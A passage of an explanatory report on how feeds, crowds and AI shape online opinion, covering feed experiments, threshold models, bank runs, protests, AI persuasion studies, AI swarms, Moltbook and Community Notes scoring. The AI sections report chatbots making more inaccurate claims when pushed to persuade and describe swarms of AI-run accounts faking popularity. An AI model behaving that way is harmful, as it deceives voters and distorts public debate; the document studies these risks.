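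Beliefs about what others approve of also moved in the direction that nobody had predicted. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated how appropriate they found toxic political posts and how appropriate they thought other Bluesky users would find them. The researchers compared these guesses with participants' own ratings. People on the chronological feed guessed about 2 points too high, while those on the engagement feed guessed about 3 points too low, underestimating how tolerant others were. People on the diversified feed guessed to within a point, though the improvement over the engagement feed was not quite statistically significant after the election (p = 0.059).

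Brady's explanation, in Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts draw angry replies, and people who see a lot of fighting conclude that the community disapproves. People on the engagement feed also personally rated toxic posts about 4 points less acceptable, so they may instead have disliked the posts and assumed that others did too. Either way, seeing more bad behaviour doesn't necessarily make it seem more acceptable.

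But people on the engagement feed did come to think that their own side disliked the other party more. That belief might lead someone to join in, while thinking that others find insults inappropriate might lead them to hold back. The participants' own views on six political issues barely changed.

The experiment found little change in behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the engagement feed had little effect. Reactions to moralised and toxic posts were so rare that, for most categories, the results rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50 to 70 percent or a rise of more than 100 to 175 percent. The feed could have raised such reactions by half without the researchers detecting it. In one analysis, the feed reduced reactions to toxic posts by 1.6 percentage points, contrary to the prediction, and raised reactions to posts about social groups by 0.5 points.

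After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did, and they logged in about as often. Brady and colleagues take this as a sign that a platform can cut divisive posts without losing users. The enjoyment ratings are useful evidence for this, but the logins are not, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day.

Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 logged in to their assigned feed at least once, and 1,475 completed the study. Among those who logged in, dropout ranged from 17 percent for the diversified feed to 22 percent for the chronological one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Loosening the rules for excluding people didn't change the conclusions. The setting is a more serious limitation, because Bluesky leans left and activity on it grew more than tenfold around the time of the study. The 2,000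 participants were also scattered among millions of other users, so the experiment couldn't detect any platform-wide effect.

### When each person waits for others

In this experiment, the feeds moved beliefs by a few points and had little visible effect on behaviour. A shift that small can matter far more when each person's action brings in the next person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person joins once a certain number of people, their threshold, are already taking part.

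Two almost identical crowds can behave very differently. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and the riot grows until it includes everyone. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow.

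People in a street can see how many others have joined, but people at home depend on what a feed shows them. Suppose the second crowd watches a feed that doubles the number taking part. After the first person breaks a window, the feed shows two participants, so both people with a threshold of 2 join. The feed then shows six, and soon everybody is rioting. If the first crowd watches a feed that leaves out the first participant, the riot stops at one person.

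These crowds are contrived, since each depends on an unbroken chain of individuals. In a larger and more realistic crowd, thresholds might follow a bell curve. The share of people taking part then settles at the first level where

share taking part = F(m × share taking part)

F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and m is the number the feed shows divided by the true number. In the table, the average person joins once 25 percent of the crowd has joined.

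| Spread of thresholds (SD, in points) | What the feed shows | Share that ends up joining |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The true number | 4% |
| 12 | 10% too many | Nearly everyone |
| 13 | The true number | Nearly everyone |
| 13 | 20% too few | 6% |

An error of 10 percent changes the outcome here because these crowds are close to a tipping point, but most crowds probably aren't. If the average threshold were 40 percent, with a spread of 12, even doubling the number would leave almost everybody at home. A distorted feed should therefore usually make no difference and occasionally make a large one, so its effect is hard to detect in an experiment run during ordinary weeks.

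A feed could make a movement look larger or smaller than it is. People who join a protest post about it more often than people who stay home, and ranking by engagement may then favour the most exciting pictures. A platform that reduces political posts, or shows them a day late, could make a large movement look small. Whether that is good depends on the action. If most people in a town want to clean up a park and each is waiting for the others, a feed that makes the effort look small keeps them from doing it.

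The model assumes that thresholds are fixed and that more participants always make joining more attractive. Both assumptions need testing against real events.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run fits the model well, because customers who wait can lose their money. Suppose a bank owes its customers $100 and can raise only $80 by selling its assets quickly. The customers who withdraw the first $80 get all their money, and the rest may get nothing. A customer who expects many others to withdraw should hurry too, even if they think the bank would be sound if everyone stayed calm. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, but in the United States it covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank.

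Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and said it needed new capital. The next day customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed the bank that morning.

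Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) examined Twitter's part in the run in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*. They found that banks with more tweets about them before the run lost more of their stock market value during it, even after accounting for the banks' losses on bonds and their uninsured deposits. Twitter activity also made these weaknesses more damaging. During the run, heavier discussion of a bank predicted losses over the following hours, and negative tweets were followed by falls in its share price within minutes. The falls were larger when the tweets came from members of the start-up community, many of whom probably had money at such banks, and when the tweets were about the trouble spreading.

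The timing makes it unlikely that slow-moving weaknesses explain the whole pattern, since a bank's bond losses don't change from one minute to the next. But breaking news could cause both a worried tweet and a fall in the share price. People who tweeted about a bank may also have been passing on what they had heard in private, and founders and investors were warning each other by email and in group chats. The study doesn't separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of having so many depositors on one network.

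Share prices also measure investors' fears, and depositors may behave differently. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), by economists Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner, uses records of payments between banks to identify 22 that suffered runs in March 2023. That is far more than the two that failed in those days, but fewer than the number whose share prices had plunged. A few large depositors drove the runs, so the typical participant was probably a company's finance department. Many banks with equally weak finances had no run. Runs were also more common at banks whose shares trade publicly, where everyone can watch the price fall. Both findings suggest that depositors were reacting to each other as well as to the banks' accounts.

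Twitter probably made the run faster, though nobody can say how much of it would have happened anyway. The bank's losses were real, and early news of them was useful to depositors. The harm came from many depositors acting on that news at once, and from customers of other banks wondering if theirs would be next.

### Protests in Russia and Hong Kong

Protests are the classic case of a threshold, because each person is safer in a large crowd than in a small one. To measure the effect of social media on protest, researchers need to know how many people would have protested without it. Comparing cities with many social media users to cities with few isn't enough, because those cities also differ in many other ways.

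*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) estimates how VK, Russia's largest social network, affected the protests of December 2011, which followed accusations of fraud in a parliamentary election. VK began in 2006 among students at St Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied, and the first users invited friends from their home towns. Some cities happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years than just before or after, which gave them a lasting head start on VK. The paper bases its estimate on these chance differences between cities.

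A 10 percent increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest by about 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. In a city with 10,000 users and 500 protesters, another 1,000 users would have brought out about 95 more protesters.

VK could have had this effect by turning people against the government or by helping people who were already angry to organise. The evidence favours the second explanation. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users. Protests were also smaller or rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, and this split should matter much more if people needed to find each other on one network than if they only got news there. VK had an effect only in cities where enough people used it, as a threshold model would predict. This benefited the protesters, who could now do together what they had already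 wanted to do.

The estimate is valid only if sending a few more students to the university in Durov's years affected protest only through VK. This is plausible because the researchers compared neighbouring years at the same university, but nobody can prove it. The study measures the effect of having VK at all, including its groups and messages, so it can't isolate the effect of feed ordering on turnout.

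An experiment in Hong Kong found the opposite of what Granovetter's model predicts. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked university students whether they planned to join an annual march for democracy and how many other students they thought would go. The day before the march, they told a randomly chosen group how many students planned to take part. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, while those who learned that it would be lower became more likely.

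The students seem to have treated each other's effort as a substitute for their own. This may be because the march took place every year and was fairly safe at the time, so one more person made little difference to anybody's risk. Numbers would matter more where only 20 people might turn up and the police are waiting. If that is right, a feed that exaggerates turnout could help start a dangerous protest and shrink a routine one. The studies also varied different things, since VK gave people a way to organise, while the Hong Kong researchers only gave them a turnout figure.

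### Staying on a platform because others do

People's decisions to use a social network depend on one another. Someone may stay on TikTok because they enjoy it, or because all their friends are there and leaving would mean missing the jokes and invitations. The two motives look the same in usage data, but they have different implications for whether the platform makes people better off.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) separated them in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much each would pay, or need to receive, for other students at their university to deactivate their accounts too. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect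 what they were paid.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount a user would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

The average student on TikTok would need to be paid $59 a month to leave alone but would pay $28 for everyone to leave together. The first figure is the usual measure of what a free service is worth to its users, but part of it reflects the loss from being the only one to leave. A group of such students would therefore stay on TikTok even though each would pay for everyone to leave. In Granovetter's terms, almost everyone has a high threshold for leaving, so nobody goes first. Students without accounts were also willing to pay for others to leave, which suggests that the platforms harm people who don't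 use them.

Users differed widely around these averages. About a third of TikTok users and half of Instagram users were no worse off for the platform's existence, and many of them would lose something they valued in a general exit. Some students may also have exaggerated their wish to quit because disliking social media is respectable, though the payments should have limited this. The question covered four weeks at one university, and a student's friends from home would have stayed online. People can also be wrong about how they would feel after quitting, as many Facebook users seem to have been before the researchers paid them to leave in 2018.

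If the result holds, the small gains in wellbeing among people whom researchers paid to deactivate their accounts are net of whatever those people lost by leaving without their friends. Leaving together could bring a larger gain, or a smaller one if much of the benefit came from time away from people who were still online. The deactivation experiments don't show which, because no group of friends left together.

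## AI-written posts and AI accounts inside the network

Language models, the software behind chatbots, now write posts, suggest replies, summarise arguments and run accounts. People who use a feed to judge what others think are therefore often reading posts written by AI, though they usually assume that other people wrote them. Researchers have measured how much AI text appears on live websites and observed how people use it there, but nearly all the evidence that it changes opinions or group decisions comes from laboratories and paid surveys.

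### Posts that sound alike

By August 2026, about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The figures for social networks are older and lower. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, though about a third of that period came before ChatGPT's release. The detectors behind such estimates sometimes mistake human writing for AI text. If the true share is 2.5 percent, a detector that catches every AI post but flags 2 percent of human ones will report about 4.5 percent.

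The usual giveaways of AI writing are unreliable. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) scored posts for signs of AI writing and compared the scores with four giveaways, including em-dashes and words like "delve". All four became more common as the score rose among posts by the same author, but only two did across all posts.

That study's link between AI text and engagement comes from live posts, but it is a correlation, and people who put more effort into their posts may also be more eager to use AI tools. If AI text does attract more reactions, feeds that rank by engagement will promote it, and other writers will have a reason to use it too.

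A laboratory experiment found that readers were less impressed. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a custom-built discussion site. The groups spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools: a chatbot to consult, suggestions for opening a conversation, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies.

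All four tools led people to write longer comments. Comments averaged 28.6 words in the groups with a chatbot and 18.8 in the groups without AI. But all four tools also drew more "dislike" reactions, and participants rated discussions with the chatbot or the conversation openers as less informative and lower in quality. The openers did spread participation more evenly within groups. The conversation also got worse for people who hadn't used the AI themselves, a small-scale version of a platform-wide effect.

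The experiment had about 25 groups per tool, and each group of strangers talked for half an hour, so it can't show how a community would adapt over months. Participants may also have rated comments lower because they suspected AI. In the groups with tools, they guessed that around 40 percent of the others were using AI, compared with 14 percent in the groups without. Only 13 to 16 percent of comments in the chatbot groups overlapped directly with the AI's text, so most people took ideas from it without copying its words.

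Thirty-four participants complained that the AI's text was too generic. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article, focuses on a similar concern, arguing that people who rely on the same models will come to write and reason more alike. Suppose a council asks five residents what to do with an empty plot. On their own, they might propose a skate park, a market, a garden, allotments and a car park. If they all ask the same chatbot first, the council may receive five well-written proposals for a garden. Each proposal could be better than the resident's own, but the council would have fewer ideas to choose from. If the residents were estimating a cost instead, they would also share the chatbot's errors, and averaging their estimates wouldn't remove them.

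Reply tools like the one in the experiment could also make discussions more alike. The tool offered agreeing, disagreeing and neutral replies, and people chose an agreeing reply 49 percent of the time and a disagreeing one 21 percent. On basic income, the most divisive topic, they chose agreement slightly more often. They might have agreed just as often in their own words, so this doesn't show that the tool suppressed disagreement. But a company that offered only the most popular kind of reply would make agreement easier to express than dissent.

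Burton and 27 other scientists reviewed these risks in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. According to *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the article, AI can bring more people into a discussion by translating for them and helping them write. But models learn from online text, so they may leave out minority views and give a false impression of agreement. People who get answers from a chatbot may also stop contributing to shared resources that the models learn from, such as Wikipedia.

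### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a post, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models told to argue for one side, and rated it again. The researchers covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

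A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent further than a 200-word message written by the same model (roughly 10 points compared with 7). A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeals to moral values. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, but the most persuasive setups were also less accurate:

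| | Average setup | Most persuasive setups |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The most persuasive setups produced six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

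Rand, Hause Lin and colleagues also tested chatbots on real elections, in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 American election, they had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Science in Poland. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so a chatbot could probably add less.

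Rand told AFP in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, and that about a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which could have made them more guarded. However, a chatbot on a social network would also have to hold the attention of people who aren't paid to stay.

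The effects fade much further over a longer period. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with unusually persuasive people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of all the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero).

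The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Replies on social media are usually short, so an AI account in a comment thread may have a smaller advantage than a chatbot in a private conversation. It could still reply to far more people than any debater.

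People were also poor at noticing false claims. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of the eight approaches compared, the one based on facts about the issue gained the fewest signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas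 signatures came mainly from people who already did.

That pattern resembles VK's effect in Russia, where the network seems to have helped people who were already angry protest without making anyone else angry. An AI account that reminds sympathisers to act could therefore have more effect than one that argues with opponents, though signing a petition is much easier than marching.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The tailoring result fits the small gain in Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments. However, those experiments found that conversation does increase persuasion, and their larger sample makes them better evidence on that question, at least for British adults in paid surveys.

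Reach probably matters more than persuasiveness. If one user in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 12.9 points, the average opinion on the platform would move by 0.13 points at first and by 0.02 points ten months later. A campaign would gain more by reaching ten times as many people than by using a chatbot that was 50% more persuasive. Feeds can reach that many people, but mostly with single posts that people scroll past, not with conversations.

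### Many accounts that seem independent

A persuader could also use AI to make an opinion look more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of swarms, which are groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, work towards a common goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. Swarms are dangerous because people often treat the number of voices on one side as evidence for that side.

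Suppose a town forum has 1,000 members who each post once a week about a planned bypass, 300 in favour and 700 against. Forty AI accounts that each post ten times a week in favour would make the forum look evenly split. Residents who oppose the road might then stay quiet because they think they are losing the argument, and councillors might think the public is undecided. All this could happen without any member changing their opinion. Discounting an author's repeated posts, as X does, would help less if new accounts cost almost nothing.

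A swarm of AI accounts, like heavy reposting, makes one source look like many and so weakens the crowd's judgement. Schroeder and colleagues fear that real people will then repeat the swarm's claims alongside the fake accounts.

The warning describes deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings made with AI, that appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Swarms that sway whole populations, by contrast, are a projection by its 22 authors, who say the harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond.

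Past evidence gives some reason to doubt how much such campaigns change opinions. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran large numbers of fake Twitter accounts by hand. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on what paid staff can write. Cheaper writing would not by itself help such a campaign reach people beyond a small, interested minority.

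Swarms of AI accounts could do harm by creating distrust, even if they persuade nobody. Once people suspect that many accounts are fake, they may dismiss real opponents as bots or move to private groups. Ranking algorithms and readers may also rely more on follower counts and verification badges, which would shift attention from ordinary users to celebrities and politicians. Platforms have mixed incentives, since fake accounts raise engagement figures but drive people away if they become too obvious. One proposal is for platforms to look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether individual posts are true, though genuine grassroots campaigns can look similar.

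Labels may not solve the problem either. Hackenburg and Wagner's team note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes a laboratory game in which players saw how many others had chosen to cooperate, and only some players were told that the others were bots. People's tendency to follow the crowd persisted even with bots.

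### A network built for AI agents

Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as posting. Humans were "welcome to observe". *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's home page soon displayed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is about one post for every two registered agents, so many accounts can't have posted. Reuters reported that Meta bought the site in March.

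In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 AI agents on Moltbook for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. Evidence that people learn what to post from likes is mixed. So if AI accounts on human networks respond as strongly as these agents did, a ranking rule could change what they write faster than it changes what people write. That is a guess, because agents on Moltbook write for each other and can take instructions from their owners.

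Attention on Moltbook was extremely unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for songs in the music market when the site listed the most popular first. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people in the music market could see all 48 songs, while most posts on a site with over a million will go unread whether the readers are people or software. Still, the Moltbook figure suggests that replacing human readers with software doesn't by itself spread attention more evenly.

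It isn't clear how far these studies of a live network describe AI acting alone. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats the site as having no humans in the loop. But "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", a report by the security company Wiz, describes a leak of millions of the site's access keys, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that the site's novelty and speed make its network data hard to interpret. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents are socialising or only producing text that looks like it, which matters for anyone who wants to use such a site to predict how people behave.

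### Bots that help a group

Software accounts can also help people coordinate. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported in *Nature* on a game in which 20 people in a network each choose a colour and win if no two neighbours match. Players see only their neighbours' colours, so a group can get stuck even when every player chooses sensibly.

For example, suppose four people in a line each choose red or blue, and each wants a different colour from their neighbours. Ann, Bill, Cara and Dev have chosen red, blue, blue and red. Bill and Cara clash, but neither gains by switching, because Bill would then clash with Ann and Cara with Dev. Ann and Dev have no reason to switch either. If Ann then switches to blue by mistake, Bill clashes with both neighbours and switches to red. The line becomes blue, red, blue, red, with no clashes. Ann's mistake briefly added a clash but let the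 group find the solution.

Shirado and Christakis added three bots to some of the groups and programmed them to occasionally choose at random. Bots that were only slightly random and had central positions in the network cut the median time to a solution by more than half. The human players also solved conflicts among themselves more easily. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) found in simulations that the benefit depends on when the random choices occur and who is in the group.

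The bots were simple programs, and everyone in the game wanted the same result. People arguing about a tax on a social network want different results, so an account that behaved randomly would not help them in the same way. Random behaviour might help people who share a goal but have settled on a poor arrangement, such as commuters who all use the same crowded road.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added bots to a public-goods game played by 1,024 people in 64 networks. In this game, each player can give up some money to bring others a larger benefit. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping their own money, so cooperation usually declines. When bots using only local information intervened in the players' choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent.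 This worked better than the other bot strategies they tried.

The result is relevant to feeds because recommenders also influence who meets whom by suggesting accounts to follow. But the researchers chose cooperation as the goal and could measure it exactly, whereas a platform would first have to decide which connections are good for its users.

Language models can also draft a group's common position. Michael Henry Tessler, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system in *Science* in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. Participants generally preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human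 mediators, and their views were less divided afterwards.

The round of criticism let dissenters correct the draft, which partly addresses Burton's worry that AI summaries leave out minority views. But a less divided group doesn't always make a better decision. In the Zurich experiment on crowds, people's answers converged without the group becoming more accurate, and a well-written statement could make a group think it agrees more than it does. The groups that criticised the drafts were also small and had volunteered to discuss politics. On a large platform, organised users could flood the process with opinions, and AI accounts would make that easier.

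### Asking the platform's chatbot

On X, users can tag Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, under a post to get a public reply. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports that they mostly do this to check what they are reading or have it explained. The question is usually just "is this true?", according to *Fact-check?* (2026), which sorts the disputes by whether they concern a fact, a quotation, or an image or recording that may be fake.

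X also has Community Notes, in which registered volunteers attach short corrections to misleading posts. Only 4.9 percent of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about had received a proposed note. *Asking Grok* concludes that demand for fact-checking exceeds supply. Some of the gap is expected, since many of the posts were probably accurate and needed no correction. Grok can also confirm that a post is true, whereas volunteers write notes mainly about posts they think are misleading.

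These figures measure how people use Grok on a live network, not whether its answers improve what they believe. An answer under a popular post could inform or mislead thousands of people within minutes. Wrong answers are some cause for worry, because participants in the persuasion experiments could barely tell a chatbot's false claims from its true ones. To measure the effect, X could hide Grok's replies from a random group of users, then later ask both that group and other users whether the claims Grok had addressed were true.

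## Ranking for agreement, accuracy or news instead of engagement

Volunteers and AI programs can both propose Community Notes, but X displays only the few that score well enough with volunteer raters. The score uses bridging-based ranking, which favours content that gets approval from people who usually disagree. A feed could rank posts the same way, rank them by how likely they are to make readers' beliefs more accurate, or reserve places for news. The rest of the ranking process can stay the same.

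### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note counted as helpful if at least 84 percent of its raters said so, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. If nearly all of a note's raters came from one political side, that side could put it on display alone. On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a model that predicts how each person will rate each note, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

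predicted rating = overall mean + rater's tendency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's tendency is how generous that person's ratings usually are. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. If a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product raises the prediction, and if the signs differ, the product lowers it. The software chooses all these values together to make the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, so they may also reflect disagreements that have nothing to do with party.

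Suppose 100 people with average generosity rate two notes, and the overall mean is 0.2. Eighty have a viewpoint of −1 and twenty have a viewpoint of 1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from the 20 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from everyone | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| General helpfulness in the model | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Viewpoint in the model | −0.45 | 0 |

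Note A has the higher average, but the model attributes much of its support to shared viewpoint. It predicts 0.2 + 0.25 + (−1 × −0.45) = 0.9 for the 80 and 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0 for the 20. Viewpoint explains none of the variation in note B's ratings, so the model counts all of that note's support above the mean as helpfulness.

Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 to appear on X. It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Note B passes and note A fails. Ratings continue to count for two weeks, so X can stop showing a note it has already displayed.

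The example leaves out one feature of the real system, which pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero until enough people have rated it. Laprevotte calculates that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no support:

helpfulness = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Average support here is how far, on average, the ratings exceed what the mean, the raters' tendencies and the viewpoints predict. It is 0.5 for note B. If the note's raters were evenly divided between the two sides, its helpfulness would be 0.26 after 10 ratings and 0.40 after 36. This gradual rise protects against a few lucky or coordinated early votes, much as the imaginary views do in the planned trial on Bluesky.

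It also means that a supporting rating can disqualify a note. Suppose note B has exactly 36 ratings, and one more person calls it "somewhat helpful". That rating is 0.3 above the mean, so it supports the note, but the note's helpfulness falls from 0.400 to 0.398 and it no longer qualifies. Any supporting rating less than 0.40 above the mean has this effect. In November 2025 X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

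### Speed, coverage and sharing

Contributors created 857,256 notes between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, and X displayed 91,670 of them, or 11 percent. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* reported in 2025 that the proportion of notes rated helpful had been broadly falling since May 2024. Many notes fail because they get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every main condition except helpfulness, and found that a third already had enough average support and needed only more ratings of the same kind. Most older notes in that position were unlikely to get them, since 69 percent received no ratings from established raters after the first three days.

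The other weakness is that notes appear late. Bertani and colleagues cite estimates that X displays a note 26 hours after the post on average, while a post gets half its reposts in about six hours. Some very slow notes raise that average, so a typical note may appear sooner, but Laprevotte cites research in which about 80 percent of a post's engagement had already happened when its note appeared.

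Displaying a note on a post seems to reduce sharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by X's own Community Notes team, cites one study that found a 46 percent drop in reposts after a note appeared and another that found 62 percent less spread. Both studies compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Even if they are right, the effect on a post's total reach can be modest. If a note arrives after 80 percent of the reposts and cuts the rest by 46 percent, it prevents about 9 percent of the total. This fits another finding that Laprevotte cites, that introducing the programme reduced total engagement with misinformation only to a limited extent.

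Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes, and X has built its own, the Community Writer. It takes posts on which users have requested a note or asked Grok for a check, drafts several notes, and drops those that another model predicts raters will reject. After submitting a note, it deletes the note if the ratings are poor. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X displayed, while using only 22 percent of the raters' effort. When other writers had also proposed a note on the same post, the program was first 60 percent of the time.

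The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent in about a year, which Miller and colleagues attribute partly to AI writers. On 42 percent of posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. The team takes this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, though some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer. Faster writing does not remove the slower step of rating. A note still needs at least about ten ratings, and 54 percent of undecided notes had fewer.

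### Who can block a note

Note A in the example could be accurate. If the 20 people who rated it 0 believe a false claim, the model treats their rejection as a difference of viewpoint, and the correction stays hidden. *Community Notes* (2025) reports the criticism that bridging favours topics people can agree on and neglects contentious claims that can be checked. Election rumours are likely to be among those claims. Renée DiResta, who has researched these rumours for several election cycles, built her own AI note writer for the 2026 midterms. She supports the programme because a correction from ordinary users can reach people who dismiss official ones, but in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) she also warns that consensus has its limits.

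The notes that pass seem to be reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on Covid-19 vaccines that found 97 percent entirely accurate. Requiring agreement across viewpoints therefore seems to let through few false corrections but block many true ones.

People can also organise to remove a note. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a post that made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. X displayed a note correcting it within about three hours. The account behind the post then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and a day later X had stopped displaying the note. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals on that channel and one other.

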